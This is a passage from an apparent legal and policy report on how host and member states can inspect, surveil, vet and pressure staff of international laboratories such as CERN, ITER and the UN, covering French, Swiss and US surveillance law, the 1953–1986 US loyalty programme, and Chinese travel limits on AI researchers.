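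The agreement affects individuals mainly through their health records. CERN's dosimetry service, which measures radiation exposure, regularly sends each person's results to both host states for their national registers. These transfers are a routine safety measure and do not use the clauses against anyone.

The documents on CERN's agreements describe no use of the clauses against a person, such as an order barring a named physicist from the site. Fuchs gives figures for rescue operations but not for police or security measures. The fire service of the Ain, the French department next to Geneva, came to CERN once in 2016, four times in 2017 and once in 2018, while Geneva's came four times in 2016 and three times in 2017. France had no need to invoke article XXII against Hicheur, and nobody reported that it had done so.

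As with prosecutions, this silence is only weak evidence that no host has ever used a clause in this way.

### ITER and French law

France reached a different kind of agreement with ITER, the fusion project. It took effect in April 2008, and the Journal officiel de la République française published it in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008 portant publication de l'accord* (2008). The agreement lists the areas in which French law applies to ITER and gives French officials specific powers to enforce that law. It has no general security clause or refuge rule.

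ITER's buildings are inviolable, and French officials normally need its Director-General's prior consent to enter. But the agreement treats that consent as given for many inspections. France and ITER agree on an inspection programme that includes unannounced visits, with five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year at first. Inspectors who find a problem may return until both sides agree that ITER has fixed it. The agreement also presumes consent in a fire or similar event that might threaten public safety.

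ITER's privileges do not exempt it from French rules on nuclear safety, nuclear materials or protection against malicious acts such as theft and sabotage. If ITER breaks these rules and the two sides cannot settle the matter in time, France may impose protective measures and, in an urgent case, order ITER to stop operating its installations. It may do so without delay if there is a serious and imminent risk. The 2010 draft for CERN mentions only a request to suspend operations. Disputes between France and ITER can go to arbitration, but the agreement does not require France to wait for the outcome before acting.

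This detailed list is in some ways safer for ITER's employees than CERN's security clause. A French official who wants to enter an office must identify a power that covers the visit, and a power to inspect a cooling system, for example, does not allow the official to arrest the engineer who runs it. Like CERN, ITER must cooperate with the police and the courts, but there is no general phrase about national security that France could interpret broadly to justify entry without consent.

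Under the list, ITER must also give France information that CERN's clauses do not expressly require. It must immediately report any event that may be linked to a malicious act or that affects the security of its materials or installations. If a manager discovers that an engineer has copied the access codes to a nuclear store, ITER has to tell the French authorities without first completing its own investigation, and they can then intercept the engineer outside the gate.

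## Surveillance of staff and of the organisation's communications

Police need the Director-General's consent to search an office at CERN, but an intelligence service may be able to read the same files remotely. Suppose an engineer who lives in France writes a report on a CERN computer. From home, she complains about it to her sister on her own phone, and later sends her manager a correction through her CERN account. The report belongs to the organisation, and CERN's treaties protect it. The phone call is personal and has almost no treaty protection. The correction is official, but like the call, it leaves her home over a French carrier's network, so a service that monitors her line may collect both.

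### The wording on archives and messages

| Text | Archives and documents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Federal Council, 1955 agreement | CERN's archives and all documents "qui lui appartiennent ou se trouvent en sa possession" (that it owns or possesses) are inviolable | "Aucune censure" (no censorship) of duly authenticated official communications, whatever the channel |
| French Status Agreement, in Taittinger's summary | No mention | Official correspondence is inviolable |
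| CERN, 2004 Protocol | Inviolability for "all documents in whatever form", "wherever located and by whomsoever held" | Circulation of official material "shall not be restricted in any way" |

The Protocol's wording on documents suits modern storage best, because a CERN file on a commercial provider's server still belongs to CERN. Article 4 of the Swiss agreement does not mention location, but article 6 protects CERN's property, wherever it is, from any "ingérence" (interference) by a public authority. France accepted similar wording in its agreement with another intergovernmental laboratory, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, under which documents that the laboratory owns or holds are inviolable wherever they are (Journal officiel de la République française, 1977).

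The Swiss rule on messages covers official communications only if they are "duly authenticated". That phrase suits a stamped letter or a telegram better than an engineer's email to her manager.

Staff have limited protection of their own. Under article 10 of the Protocol, official documents in an official's hands are inviolable, so a CERN report is protected even in her briefcase. This protection does not extend to her diary, bank statements or private messages. Her functional immunity does not prevent a wiretap either, because it is immunity from legal process, and a wiretap is not legal process.

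Users are less protected than employees. A visiting physicist's email is often stored on her university's server and concerns her university's research, so it is neither in CERN's possession nor clearly CERN's property. Because users far outnumber employees, much of the scientific communication at the laboratory probably falls outside the rules on archives.

### Whether secret interception breaches inviolability

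A host state could argue that copying CERN's communications does not censor them, restrict their circulation or violate CERN's archives. Censorship usually means stopping or altering a message, and a copied email still arrives. An archive consists of documents that someone keeps, whereas a signal in a cable is in transit, and the host takes it from the carrier, not from CERN. The negotiators could also have barred the host from monitoring CERN's communications, but did not.

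The opposing argument is that "inviolable" rules out copying as well as seizure. CERN's treaties protect its property from seizure in one article and make its documents inviolable in another, so the second rule presumably adds something. If police photographed every page in a filing cabinet and put the papers back, few lawyers would say the archive had remained inviolate. It would be odd if the police could lawfully copy the same pages when they were sent by cable. The French agreement makes the argument easier to make, since it protects the correspondence itself. An organisation also has little independence from a host that reads its negotiating position before every council meeting.

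State practice gives this second view some support. Governments caught listening usually deny it, decline to comment or promise to stop, and seldom claim a right to do it. In March 2014, after Australian agents had seized papers from a lawyer's office in Canberra, the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere in any way with communications between Timor-Leste and its legal advisers about a dispute between the two countries. The order was provisional and concerned a state's legal advice, not an organisation's archives, but it treated the confidentiality of communications as something international law may protect even when the messages are still delivered.

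The second view is more convincing for official letters, emails and stored files. It is weaker for connection data, which show who contacted whom and when but not what they wrote. A carrier creates those records for its own purposes, so it is hard to call them CERN's documents.

A host could also rely on its security clause. But Switzerland must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit, which is hard to reconcile with a tap it never discloses. Switzerland might reply that circumstances never permitted disclosure, and CERN could go to arbitration only if it learned of the tap.

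### France

France's current rules on intelligence surveillance date from 2015, several years after the domestic service read Hicheur's email. *French Intelligence Laws*, a translation by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, explains that parliament passed one law on surveillance inside France and another on international communications. Both are now part of the internal security code.

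France's *LOI no 2015-912 du 24 juillet 2015 relative au renseignement* guarantees the secrecy of correspondence and the inviolability of the home, but lets public authorities interfere with them where the public interest requires it and the law provides for it. Article L. 811-3 of the *Code de la sécurité intérieure* lists the purposes that justify surveillance, including national defence, major foreign-policy interests, the prevention of foreign interference and France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests".

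The services therefore do not have to suspect anyone of a crime. They may act for the "defence and promotion" of these interests, and promotion could include gaining an advantage for France. CERN's published physics is unlikely to be targeted for its scientific content, but secret research in a field that the French government considered decisive would fit the wording well.

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif au renseignement* (2015), an intermediate version of the law, sets out the procedure for authorising surveillance. A minister sends the Prime Minister a written request that gives the technique, the purpose, the reasons and the people or places concerned. If the service does not know a person's name, it may use an identifier, such as a phone number, or the person's position. An independent commission of four members of parliament, four senior judges and a communications expert gives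 its opinion, usually through a single member within 24 hours. The Prime Minister then decides, and can authorise surveillance for up to four months at a time.

No judge normally has to approve the surveillance in advance. If the commission objects and the Prime Minister wants to go ahead, the case now goes to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which must rule within 24 hours.

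Neither the Senate's version nor the law that followed exempts international officials, such as CERN engineers. The Senate wanted the full commission to consider any request against a member of parliament, a judge, a lawyer or a journalist. The law in force goes further and forbids surveillance of these four groups that is based on their professional work.

CERN's agreement with France may still give its correspondence some protection, because article 55 of the French constitution ranks a ratified treaty above an ordinary statute. The commission could therefore object to a request to read CERN's official mail. But the commission works in secret and CERN takes no part in its proceedings, so CERN would have to rely on it to consider the treaty unprompted.

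The law on international communications is broader. It covers communications that people send or receive abroad, as the Conseil constitutionnel explained in a 2015 decision. According to the Conseil's commentary on that decision, it allows surveillance for the same purposes as inside France. Jacques (2021) notes in *Amendement No DN17* that the Prime Minister can authorise the use of communications from whole geographical areas, organisations or groups of people, as well as individuals. The word "organisations" is wide enough to include an international laboratory.

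The distinction between domestic and international traffic is awkward for CERN because many of its staff live in France and work in Geneva, so a call from home to the office can be an international communication. Under French law, an intelligence service will normally need the domestic procedure to monitor an employee individually if she uses a French number, but a colleague with a Swiss number has less protection.

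French services can also search for suspicious behaviour without choosing a person first. The Sénat (2026) describes a technique called "the algorithm", which scans connection data on carriers' networks for patterns the services have defined. Parliament allowed it as an experiment in 2015 and made it permanent in 2021. According to Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*, a summary of a parliamentary report, a later law extended it to foreign interference, again as an experiment. A scientist who regularly calls her own country's embassy for innocent reasons could still resemble someone working for a foreign state.

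A ruling by the Conseil constitutionnel in June 2025 forced the government to revise the rules on this scanning. The government put new rules in article 18 of a military spending bill, which became law in August 2026 as the French Parliament's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026 actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026).

Another change could affect people who drive across a border to a laboratory. Intelligence Online's *French public order bill gives intelligence services access to vehicle surveillance* (2026) reported in July that the French interior ministry wanted the bill to give intelligence services broader access to data from number-plate cameras. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the Conseil constitutionnel has since upheld almost all of the law. A service could use such data to work out when a physicist commutes and whose house she visits, without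 asking CERN for anything.

About 24,300 people were under surveillance in France in 2024, according to Theatrum Belli, and preventing terrorism was the most common purpose. The figure does not show how many, if any, worked for international organisations.

### Switzerland

The Swiss Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, involves a judge earlier than French law does. The Federal Intelligence Service needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court before it taps a phone, hacks a computer, or bugs or searches a private room. The defence minister must then consult the foreign and justice ministers before consenting. An approval lasts up to three months, and the service can ask for an extension.

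The service must normally show a concrete threat of terrorism, espionage, weapons proliferation or an attack on critical infrastructure. If there is a serious and immediate threat, the Federal Council can also task it with supporting foreign policy or protecting Switzerland as a location for industry, business and finance. Unlike French law, the act has no general ground for scientific interests, though protecting Swiss industry could cover some research.

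When an operation ends, the Swiss intelligence service must tell the person it monitored, normally within a month. It can postpone or omit this notice for security reasons, but a CERN official is still more likely to learn of a past wiretap in Switzerland than in France.

The act protects people with professional secrets, such as lawyers, doctors and journalists, when the service wants to monitor someone else through their phones or rooms. It has no such rule for international officials. The foreign minister's role is the nearest thing to a safeguard, since that ministry is responsible for CERN's agreement and would receive the complaint if CERN discovered the operation. The ministry also holds the staff list, which includes home addresses.

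Switzerland can also search traffic in cables that cross its border. Carriers must deliver the signals to a government centre, which searches them for approved terms. If both the sender and the recipient are in Switzerland, the intelligence service may not use the result. That rule does not cover an email between CERN's Geneva offices and an engineer's home in France.

In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that this cable surveillance, and similar surveillance of radio signals, violated the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The association Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals had brought the case. The court found too little protection for lawyers' and journalists' communications, weak independent supervision and no effective remedy for the people affected. It gave lawmakers five years to fix the system rather than stopping the surveillance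 immediately.

The government was already revising the act. The draft it published for consultation in 2022 would let the service use its most intrusive measures against violent extremism as well, and access some financial data. Neither the draft nor the court's reasoning depends on any special status for international officials.

### The United States

American law treats surveillance inside the country differently from surveillance abroad. Inside the country, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to convince a secret court that its target is a "foreign power" or the agent of one.

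The definition of a foreign power covers not only states but also any entity that foreign governments openly acknowledge they direct and control. An international laboratory might fit because it answers to a council of governments, though less easily if the United States is a leading member. If it does fit, a foreigner who works for it in the United States counts as an agent of a foreign power because of her job alone, even if the government does not suspect her of spying. A scientist on loan from her own government could qualify even if the laboratory does not fit, because she is that government's employee.

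Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a court can order a carrier, a landlord or another custodian to help with surveillance and keep it secret. Another part of FISA allows secret searches of buildings, including homes.

Section 702 of FISA lets the government monitor foreigners abroad more easily. The court approves general rules each year rather than individual targets, and American communications companies must hand over the data. Congress renewed the section in April 2024 for two years. Whether it is renewed again matters less to an organisation on American soil, because the section covers only targets outside the country and the core rules of 1978 have no expiry date. The United States also collects communications abroad under a presidential order, which does not require court approval for individual foreigners.

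FISA has no exemption for international officials. A 1945 statute makes the archives of international organisations inviolable, and the UN's 1946 convention forbids censorship of the UN's official communications, but neither rule mentions secret surveillance.

Nakashima and Gellman (2014), in the Washington Post's *Court gave NSA broad leeway in surveillance, documents show*, reported that a 2010 certification under Section 702 permitted the National Security Agency (NSA) to gather intelligence about international organisations such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This does not prove that the NSA used the permission against all of them.

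### Who has listened to international bodies

The best-known written request is a memo of 31 January 2003, sent in the weeks before the invasion of Iraq. In it, the NSA official Frank Koza told British colleagues that the agency was increasing its surveillance of delegations to the UN Security Council, apart from the American and British ones, and asked them for help. He wanted to know how members such as Angola, Chile and Pakistan would vote and what might change their minds. The Observer published the memo in *Revealed: US dirty tricks to win vote on Iraq war* (Bright, Vulliamy and Beaumont, 2003).

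Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, admitted leaking the memo. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004. The memo is strong evidence of an American plan and of a request for British help, but it does not show what either agency obtained. The host state was the main listener in this case, and its NSA planned to monitor diplomats even though they have much stronger immunity than a CERN physicist.

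Britain, which does not host the UN's headquarters, faced a similar accusation the day after Gun's case collapsed. Clare Short, a former cabinet minister, said that British agents had spied on the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. Prime Minister Tony Blair called her irresponsible but did not confirm or deny the claim.

Mohamed ElBaradei ran the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, so his host state was Austria. Linzer (2004), in the Washington Post's *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, reported that the American government had dozens of intercepted calls between him and Iranian diplomats. Officials were searching them for material that could help remove him from his post, but had found no evidence of serious wrongdoing. He won a third term in 2005. Linzer's sources were three unnamed American officials who had read the intercepts.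 Their accounts are good evidence that the intercepts existed, but not of how the Americans obtained them, and the target may have been the Iranians' phones. Either way, a state other than the host could listen to the calls of the head of an international organisation.

*How America Spies on Europe and the UN* (Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark, 2013), published in Der Spiegel, used NSA documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden. According to these documents, the NSA, an intelligence agency of the UN's host state, broke the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in New York in the summer of 2012. In about three weeks, the number of UN communications it had decrypted rose from 12 to 458. The NSA also found that Chinese intelligence was spying on the UN, and collected what the Chinese had taken.

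The agency's own papers are better evidence than an anonymous briefing, though its staff have some reason to overstate their successes to superiors. In October 2013 a UN spokesman, Martin Nesirky, said the United States had assured the organisation that its communications "are not and will not be monitored". He would not say whether the United States had monitored them before.

*AT&T Helped U.S. Spy on Internet on a Vast Scale* (Angwin, Savage, Larson and colleagues, 2015), published by the New York Times and ProPublica, describes how the American telephone company assisted surveillance of the UN's headquarters, which was its customer. According to NSA documents, AT&T gave technical help with a secret court order that allowed the wiretapping of all internet traffic at the headquarters. AT&T told the journalists that it did not give investigators information without a court order or other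 compulsory process, except when someone's life was in danger.

### What location adds

The AT&T documents show most clearly how a host state can use a court order to make an organisation's own carrier help with surveillance. China also spied on the UN, but it could not use an American court to compel the UN's carrier. A foreign service has to break in, recruit an employee or collect the traffic elsewhere on its route. Carriers in France and Switzerland have similar duties to help their own governments. A laboratory can protect itself somewhat by encrypting its traffic before it reaches the carrier, though the carrier will still see when messages are sent and where they go.

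Encryption makes physical access to devices more valuable, because a service that cannot read messages on the network can try to read them on the phone or laptop before the owner sends them. The host state can send officers into an engineer's flat while she is at work, and the laws of France, Switzerland and the United States all allow secret entry under certain conditions. If a neighbour reports a burglary, the police will not arrest these officers, whereas agents of another member state would be committing a crime and might be questioned by the police.

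The host has less of an advantage inside the organisation's own offices, because its officers would still need consent to enter them lawfully. But cables and people leave the site, so the host can put equipment at a telephone exchange outside the fence or approach a local contractor who works inside it. Other states can do some of this from their embassies. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA and the CIA ran listening posts in more than 80 American embassies and consulates, including the one in Vienna, where the atomic energy agency has its seat.

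A government can even face more legal obstacles to remote interception when it hosts an organisation. To monitor a foreign scientist in New York, the United States usually needs a FISA order that names or describes her. If she worked in Geneva, section 702 would let American analysts target her without individual court approval, provided they expected to obtain foreign intelligence. Of the two countries, only Switzerland could lawfully enter her flat there.

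## Vetting, residence and pressure without arrest

A state can influence who works at an international organisation without arresting anyone or tapping a phone. It can give the employer an unfavourable opinion of a candidate, delay its opinion for a year, or withhold the residence papers a family needs to live near the job. Immunity from legal process offers little protection because these measures involve no legal process. The best-documented case is the United States, which investigated the loyalty of its citizens at the United Nations from 1953 until a court stopped it in 1986.

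### How the loyalty programme began

Washington at first neither recommended nor cleared American candidates for UN jobs, because it wanted the UN to choose its staff freely. That changed in the autumn of 1949, according to a secret message to American embassies, *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Matthews, 1953). The State Department feared that communists were entering the Secretariat, so it secretly arranged with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, to comment on American employees and candidates. The comments were very brief because the information behind them was classified.

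It is unclear who wanted this arrangement. Matthews presented it as the department's initiative, but the National Archives' *Classification 138*, a short history of the FBI's files on the programme, states that Lie asked for the checks. Later in 1953, State Department officials were trying to find out how the arrangement had started.

In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee questioned American UN staff about communism and espionage. Several refused to answer, citing their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. The grand jury indicted nobody. *Plate Glass and Politics*, a Harvard Crimson article by Finkelstein, reports that UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie nevertheless suspended or dismissed about 13 people in the first two weeks of the Senate hearings and more than 20 in all. The subcommittee had called only about 30 people.

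Lie asked three lawyers, an American, a Belgian and a Briton, whether he could dismiss such people. They advised him not to employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to believe was engaged, or likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. They also advised Washington to give him the information he needed to judge. President Truman did so by issuing Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office.

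### How the checks worked

The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) sets out the procedure as later presidents amended it:

1. The Secretary-General sends the State Department the name and details of each American employee or candidate.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI, the civil service and, where appropriate, military intelligence and other agencies.
3. If they find "derogatory" information, the FBI carries out a full investigation.
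4. A Loyalty Board of at least three American officials offers the person a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses, but may withhold secret evidence.
5. The Board sends its opinion through the State Department to the Secretary-General, who decides.

The Board had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the American government, while the Secretary-General was supposed to consider whether the person was likely to engage in subversion. Matthews hoped this difference would reassure other governments that Lie still made his own decisions, but he also hoped the American information would persuade Lie to agree.

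As first issued, *Executive Order 10422* (Truman Library) required a full FBI investigation of every internationally recruited American at the UN. Lodge (1953), in *The United States Representative at the United Nations (Lodge) to the President*, counted some 2,000 cases at the UN and 1,500 at other international agencies, and asked President Eisenhower to support a first payment of $1 million.

The FBI needed the UN's consent to work inside its headquarters. Lie gave it, and agents questioned and fingerprinted American staff there. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ended the arrangement in November 1953. Papers Past's *Alleged Spy Dispute* reports that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained that same month that his agents could not follow suspects onto the premises of the International Monetary Fund and had similar trouble at the UN. The Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO)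 did not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files.

The US government could keep an American out of an international organisation more easily than it could have one removed. Franklin's *Transmission of Information under Executive Orders 10422 and 10459* records a meeting in August 1953 at which State Department officials explained the difference to the Loyalty Board. An employee could challenge a dismissal before a tribunal, so the Board should normally finish its investigation before reporting. For an applicant, the Board could pass on unfavourable information early, and the organisation might choose someone else. The investigation would then stop, and the applicant might never get the hearing that the order promised.

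According to congressional testimony quoted by Judge Troutman (1986) in *Hinton v. Devine*, by 1963 the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds under the programme, but in "many instances" had decided not to hire someone for that reason. The number of dismissals therefore greatly understates the programme's effect. The security benefit seems to have been small. According to the National Archives history, investigators found very few people with communist affiliations, and by 1975 the FBI considered Russians, not Americans, the main problem at the UN.

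### The tribunals fight back

The staff Lie had dismissed took their cases to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, an independent body that hears employment disputes. It held that refusing to answer the senators' questions was not serious misconduct, and awarded compensation in eleven cases. Hammarskjöld asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay the awards. The United States objected, and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay.

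In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held that the General Assembly could not refuse on any grounds to pay the tribunal's awards, because the tribunal was a genuine court whose judgments were final. According to the Court's summary, three judges dissented, including the American Green Hackworth. The Assembly then paid the money from a special fund, so Congress did not have to vote directly on compensating people it regarded as subversives.

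The ruling did not give anyone their job back, but it made dismissing staff on Washington's word expensive. It also showed that State Department officials had been wrong when they told the Loyalty Board a year earlier that the Secretary-General could remove disloyal Americans without being bound by the tribunal.

The United States put the same pressure on Americans working in Paris for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Several refused to answer the Loyalty Board's questions or to appear before it when it sat there in 1954. UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, himself an American, concluded that they lacked the integrity the job required and declined to renew their contracts. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also handles CERN's staff disputes, ruled for the employees. It held that the head of an international organisation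 must not help carry out one member state's policy towards its citizens. In 1956 the International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's power to decide four of the cases.

The UNESCO staff worked in France, where the FBI had no powers. They could still lose their jobs for refusing to cooperate with the US government, because the official who decided on their contracts treated refusal as a fault.

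### Host state or home state?

The loyalty checks did not depend on the United States hosting the UN in New York. They covered only Americans, and the order extended to any international organisation that the United States belonged to and that agreed to take part. The WHO in Geneva agreed. Judge Breyer noted in *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al., Defendants, Appellants* (1984) that the WHO apparently had no such arrangement with any other country.

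Washington's other methods did depend on where the UN was.

| What the United States did | Its position when it did so |
|---|---|
| Checked the loyalty of American staff and candidates | Home state |
| Questioned American staff before a New York grand jury | Home state, with the practical advantages of a host |
| Had FBI agents approach UN staff outside the loyalty programme | Mainly host state |
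| Objected to a foreign journalist's access to UN headquarters | Host state |
| Gave the UN evidence against a Soviet translator | Host state |
| Warned that Congress might cut funding | The UN's largest contributor |

The FBI's approaches outside the programme worried Hammarskjöld. Correspondence of the United Nations (1953) includes a confidential draft in which he set out what staff could tell agents. He thought they should answer proper questions, though the law did not require it without a court order. He wanted them not to discuss unpublished UN business, their own or colleagues' contacts with their governments, or political or religious views. Otherwise, he feared, staff might favour the host country by giving it information about other governments.

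Hammarskjöld's legal adviser, Constantin Stavropoulos, reported that colleagues thought the legal basis for the draft instructions was weak. An agent investigating espionage would have good reason to ask about a foreign government, and if the instructions leaked, they could look like obstruction. The colleagues preferred to restrict only unpublished UN information. There is no evidence that Hammarskjöld issued the draft. It is also unclear how common these approaches were. Stavropoulos wrote that nobody had come to him for advice since Hammarskjöld left on a trip, which might mean that the FBI had not approached anyone in that time.

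The same letters describe Miss Hitschmannova, a journalist for the *Pakistan Times* whom the American mission opposed as "a likely security risk". The UN found the American reasons either insubstantial or provable only by the Americans. An American diplomat then suggested that the UN look into her finances, because her newspaper paid her only $100 a month. Stavropoulos's office drafted a reply saying that she met the usual standards. A government that can keep its evidence secret may therefore fail to persuade an organisation that someone is a security risk, and still oppose that person on other grounds.

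Access to UN headquarters was sensitive because foreigners had to cross American territory to reach it. Lourie (1953), in *Implementation of the Headquarters Agreement and Section 6 Reservation*, preferred a practical arrangement with Hammarskjöld to a dispute over the legal position. Later in the decade, the United States gave Hammarskjöld evidence that Viktor Petrov, a Soviet translator at the UN, had tried to obtain defence information. Hammarskjöld dismissed him, so the United States secured his removal without having to prove its case in court.

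The threat to funding may have mattered more than any of this. Matthews told the embassies that Congress would probably withhold money, or forbid Americans to take UN jobs without clearance, if the Assembly did not let the Secretary-General remove subversive Americans. He thought most members would accept the lawyers' advice only if they believed American support for the UN depended on it. Any member that pays a large share of an organisation's budget can make a similar threat, wherever the organisation is based.

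### How the programme ended

The programme lasted more than thirty years, until American courts ended it on free-speech grounds. In 1952, *Time*'s "Runaway Jury" defended the dismissals by citing an old remark by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that a man may have a right to talk politics but has no right to be a policeman. In 1984, Breyer wrote that American law had long since abandoned that view.

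David Ozonoff, the doctor in Breyer's case, had passed a full FBI investigation before working for the WHO in 1970. He wanted to return without another check, but the WHO would not consider his application until he agreed to one. The appeals court held that the order discouraged lawful political speech because it let investigators count advocacy of revolution against applicants who had never encouraged anyone to break the law. The court limited its ruling to WHO applicants.

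William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who wrote books about China, brought the second case. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had hired him for a grassland project in Inner Mongolia in 1980, 1981 and 1982, and he had passed a loyalty check each time. In 1983 his clearance did not arrive, and the organisation told him it could not complete his appointment without it. He returned to the project as a Chinese government employee. He sued in 1984, and the clearance came through within days of a court conference.

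The government argued that its opinions were only advisory, so the organisation had been free to hire Hinton anyway. That was formally true, but he lost the job without receiving any unfavourable opinion. Judge Troutman found that the order never defined "derogatory information" or "loyalty". He also objected that officials could pass damaging material to an employer before the person had a chance to answer it.

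On 8 April 1986 he struck down the whole order. He barred the government from advising any international organisation on the loyalty of any American citizen (Roy, 1986, *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*). The government appealed, then asked to withdraw its appeal. The Board's rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2003, after its work had ended, under the heading International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board (1953).

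Hinton and Ozonoff won because the American constitution protected them from their own government. International law had helped the dismissed staff obtain compensation, but it had not stopped the checks. A foreign applicant living abroad would have found it much harder to make a free-speech claim in an American court.

### Identity cards, visas and lists of families

Present agreements between laboratories and their hosts are meant to prevent a host from using ordinary immigration control to choose the staff. Article 12 of CERN's 1955 *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* exempts the people CERN invites from the Swiss aliens police's restrictions on entry and controls on residence. Switzerland would therefore need another basis, such as the agreement's security clause, to keep out a physicist CERN had invited.

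Under article 19, CERN must send Switzerland a list of its officials and their families. The article does not let Switzerland approve or reject appointments, but it also does not prohibit checking the names against police or intelligence files. A police or intelligence service that wanted to approach an engineer from a particular country could use the list to find candidates.

CERN's Swiss employees can be called up for military service, which gives the Swiss government a form of control over them that it does not have over their foreign colleagues. Under article 18 of its agreement with Switzerland, CERN tells the government which of its Swiss staff owe service, and the two settle on a short list of people whose duties exempt them. If Switzerland mobilises, CERN may ask it to postpone the others' call-up, but the agreement does not oblige the government to do so.

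ITER sends the French authorities a similar list at least once a year and also reports each arrival and departure. Under the agreement in the Journal officiel de la République française, staff need neither a work permit nor a residence permit if they hold a special French identity card. Their spouses need the card to work without a permit. A delay in issuing it could therefore leave a family without a second income, even though France has no formal veto over the appointment.

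These privileges usually end with the job. When CERN stopped cooperating with Russia on 30 November 2024, several hundred scientists affiliated with Russian institutes lost their access to the laboratory, and those with French or Swiss permits tied to that work had to give them up. CERN's Council, in which all the member states vote, made the decision, so it was not an act of host-state pressure.

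### French checks on nuclear sites and research zones

French law allows the operator of a site the state considers vital, such as a nuclear plant, to request a background check on anyone who needs access. Officials consult police and other security files and advise the operator. Since 2017 a specialised command, CoSSeN, has handled these checks for civil nuclear sites. A person can therefore lose access to their workplace over information that would not support a criminal charge.

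ITER's agreement with France does not mention background checks on staff, but it requires ITER to apply French rules on protection against malicious acts and lets French authorities verify compliance. Screening is one of the main ways to keep a saboteur out of a nuclear site, so the better reading is that France can require it, at least for sensitive areas. ITER could object if France used the checks to exclude nationals of a particular member, because the same agreement protects the staff's complete independence. Such an objection is plausible because China and Russia are both members of ITER.

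French universities and institutes have a separate system to protect research that could help a foreign military, spread weapons or damage the country's economic interests. The sensitive parts of a laboratory become a *zone à régime restrictif* (restricted zone). The institution may let a doctoral student, visiting researcher or employee work there only after the responsible ministry gives a favourable opinion. Entering without authorisation is a criminal offence.

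These zones belong to French institutions and do not give France a general power to vet CERN's staff, but they can affect CERN's users. If a French institute hires an Iranian physicist to build electronics for a CERN detector and assembles them in a restricted zone, the French ministry can stop him from doing that part of the job by denying him access. CERN would have no say, because the laboratory is not its own.

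### Becoming an informant

An informant is someone who secretly gives information to a police or intelligence service without being one of its officers. Recruitment usually begins with a conversation. The service may offer money, a favour or help with a problem, and foreign scientists often have problems that only a government can solve.

American prosecutors secretly charged Sirous Asgari, an Iranian materials scientist, with stealing trade secrets from a university in Ohio, and agents arrested him when he landed in the United States in 2017. According to Asgari, whose account the *New Yorker* published in 2020, the FBI had offered to have the case dropped if he became an informant, and he refused. His account is the main evidence for the offer. In November 2019 a judge acquitted him after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. Immigration officers then detained him because he had no valid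 visa, and he did not get home until June 2020.

An engineer at GE Aviation, also in Ohio, accepted a similar approach. He was born in China and had given a talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017 without telling his employer. A Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, had arranged the visit. When the FBI confronted the engineer, he had an obvious reason to cooperate, since his job and possibly his freedom were at risk. He kept writing to Xu under the bureau's supervision and drew him to Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018.

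A home state can do the same when a scientist visits. Ahmadreza Djalali, a specialist in disaster medicine, lived in Sweden and held posts at several European universities. Iran arrested him in 2016 while he was visiting at the invitation of Iranian universities, and later sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. He wrote from prison that Iranian intelligence had earlier asked him to spy in Europe and that he had refused. Iran denies that his refusal was the reason for the case against him.

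None of the three worked for an international laboratory, but functional immunity would have done little to help a CERN or ITER scientist who had visa trouble or was arrested at home.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

China has used travel controls to influence people who work on AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had handed over their passports and could not travel freely.

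These reports relied on unnamed sources, and China has not published a general rule. The practice may therefore vary between companies and cities.

The founders of Manus, an AI start-up, had moved the company from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it at the end of 2025. In March 2026, while Beijing was reviewing the sale, the *Financial Times* reported that China had called two of the founders to a meeting and then stopped them from leaving the country. Singapore hosted the company but could do nothing about the travel restriction once the founders were in China.

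The American loyalty programme depended on the employer to act on its opinion. The UN could have hired a person despite an unfavourable report, and the tribunals made it pay compensation when it gave in too readily. An exit ban does not need the employer's cooperation. An international laboratory can offer a Chinese researcher a contract, a visa and immunity, but she still cannot start work if her government keeps her passport. The ban affects only people who are in China or need to go back there, whereas the American programme could affect applicants even in Rome or Geneva.

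### How companies and governments vet AI researchers

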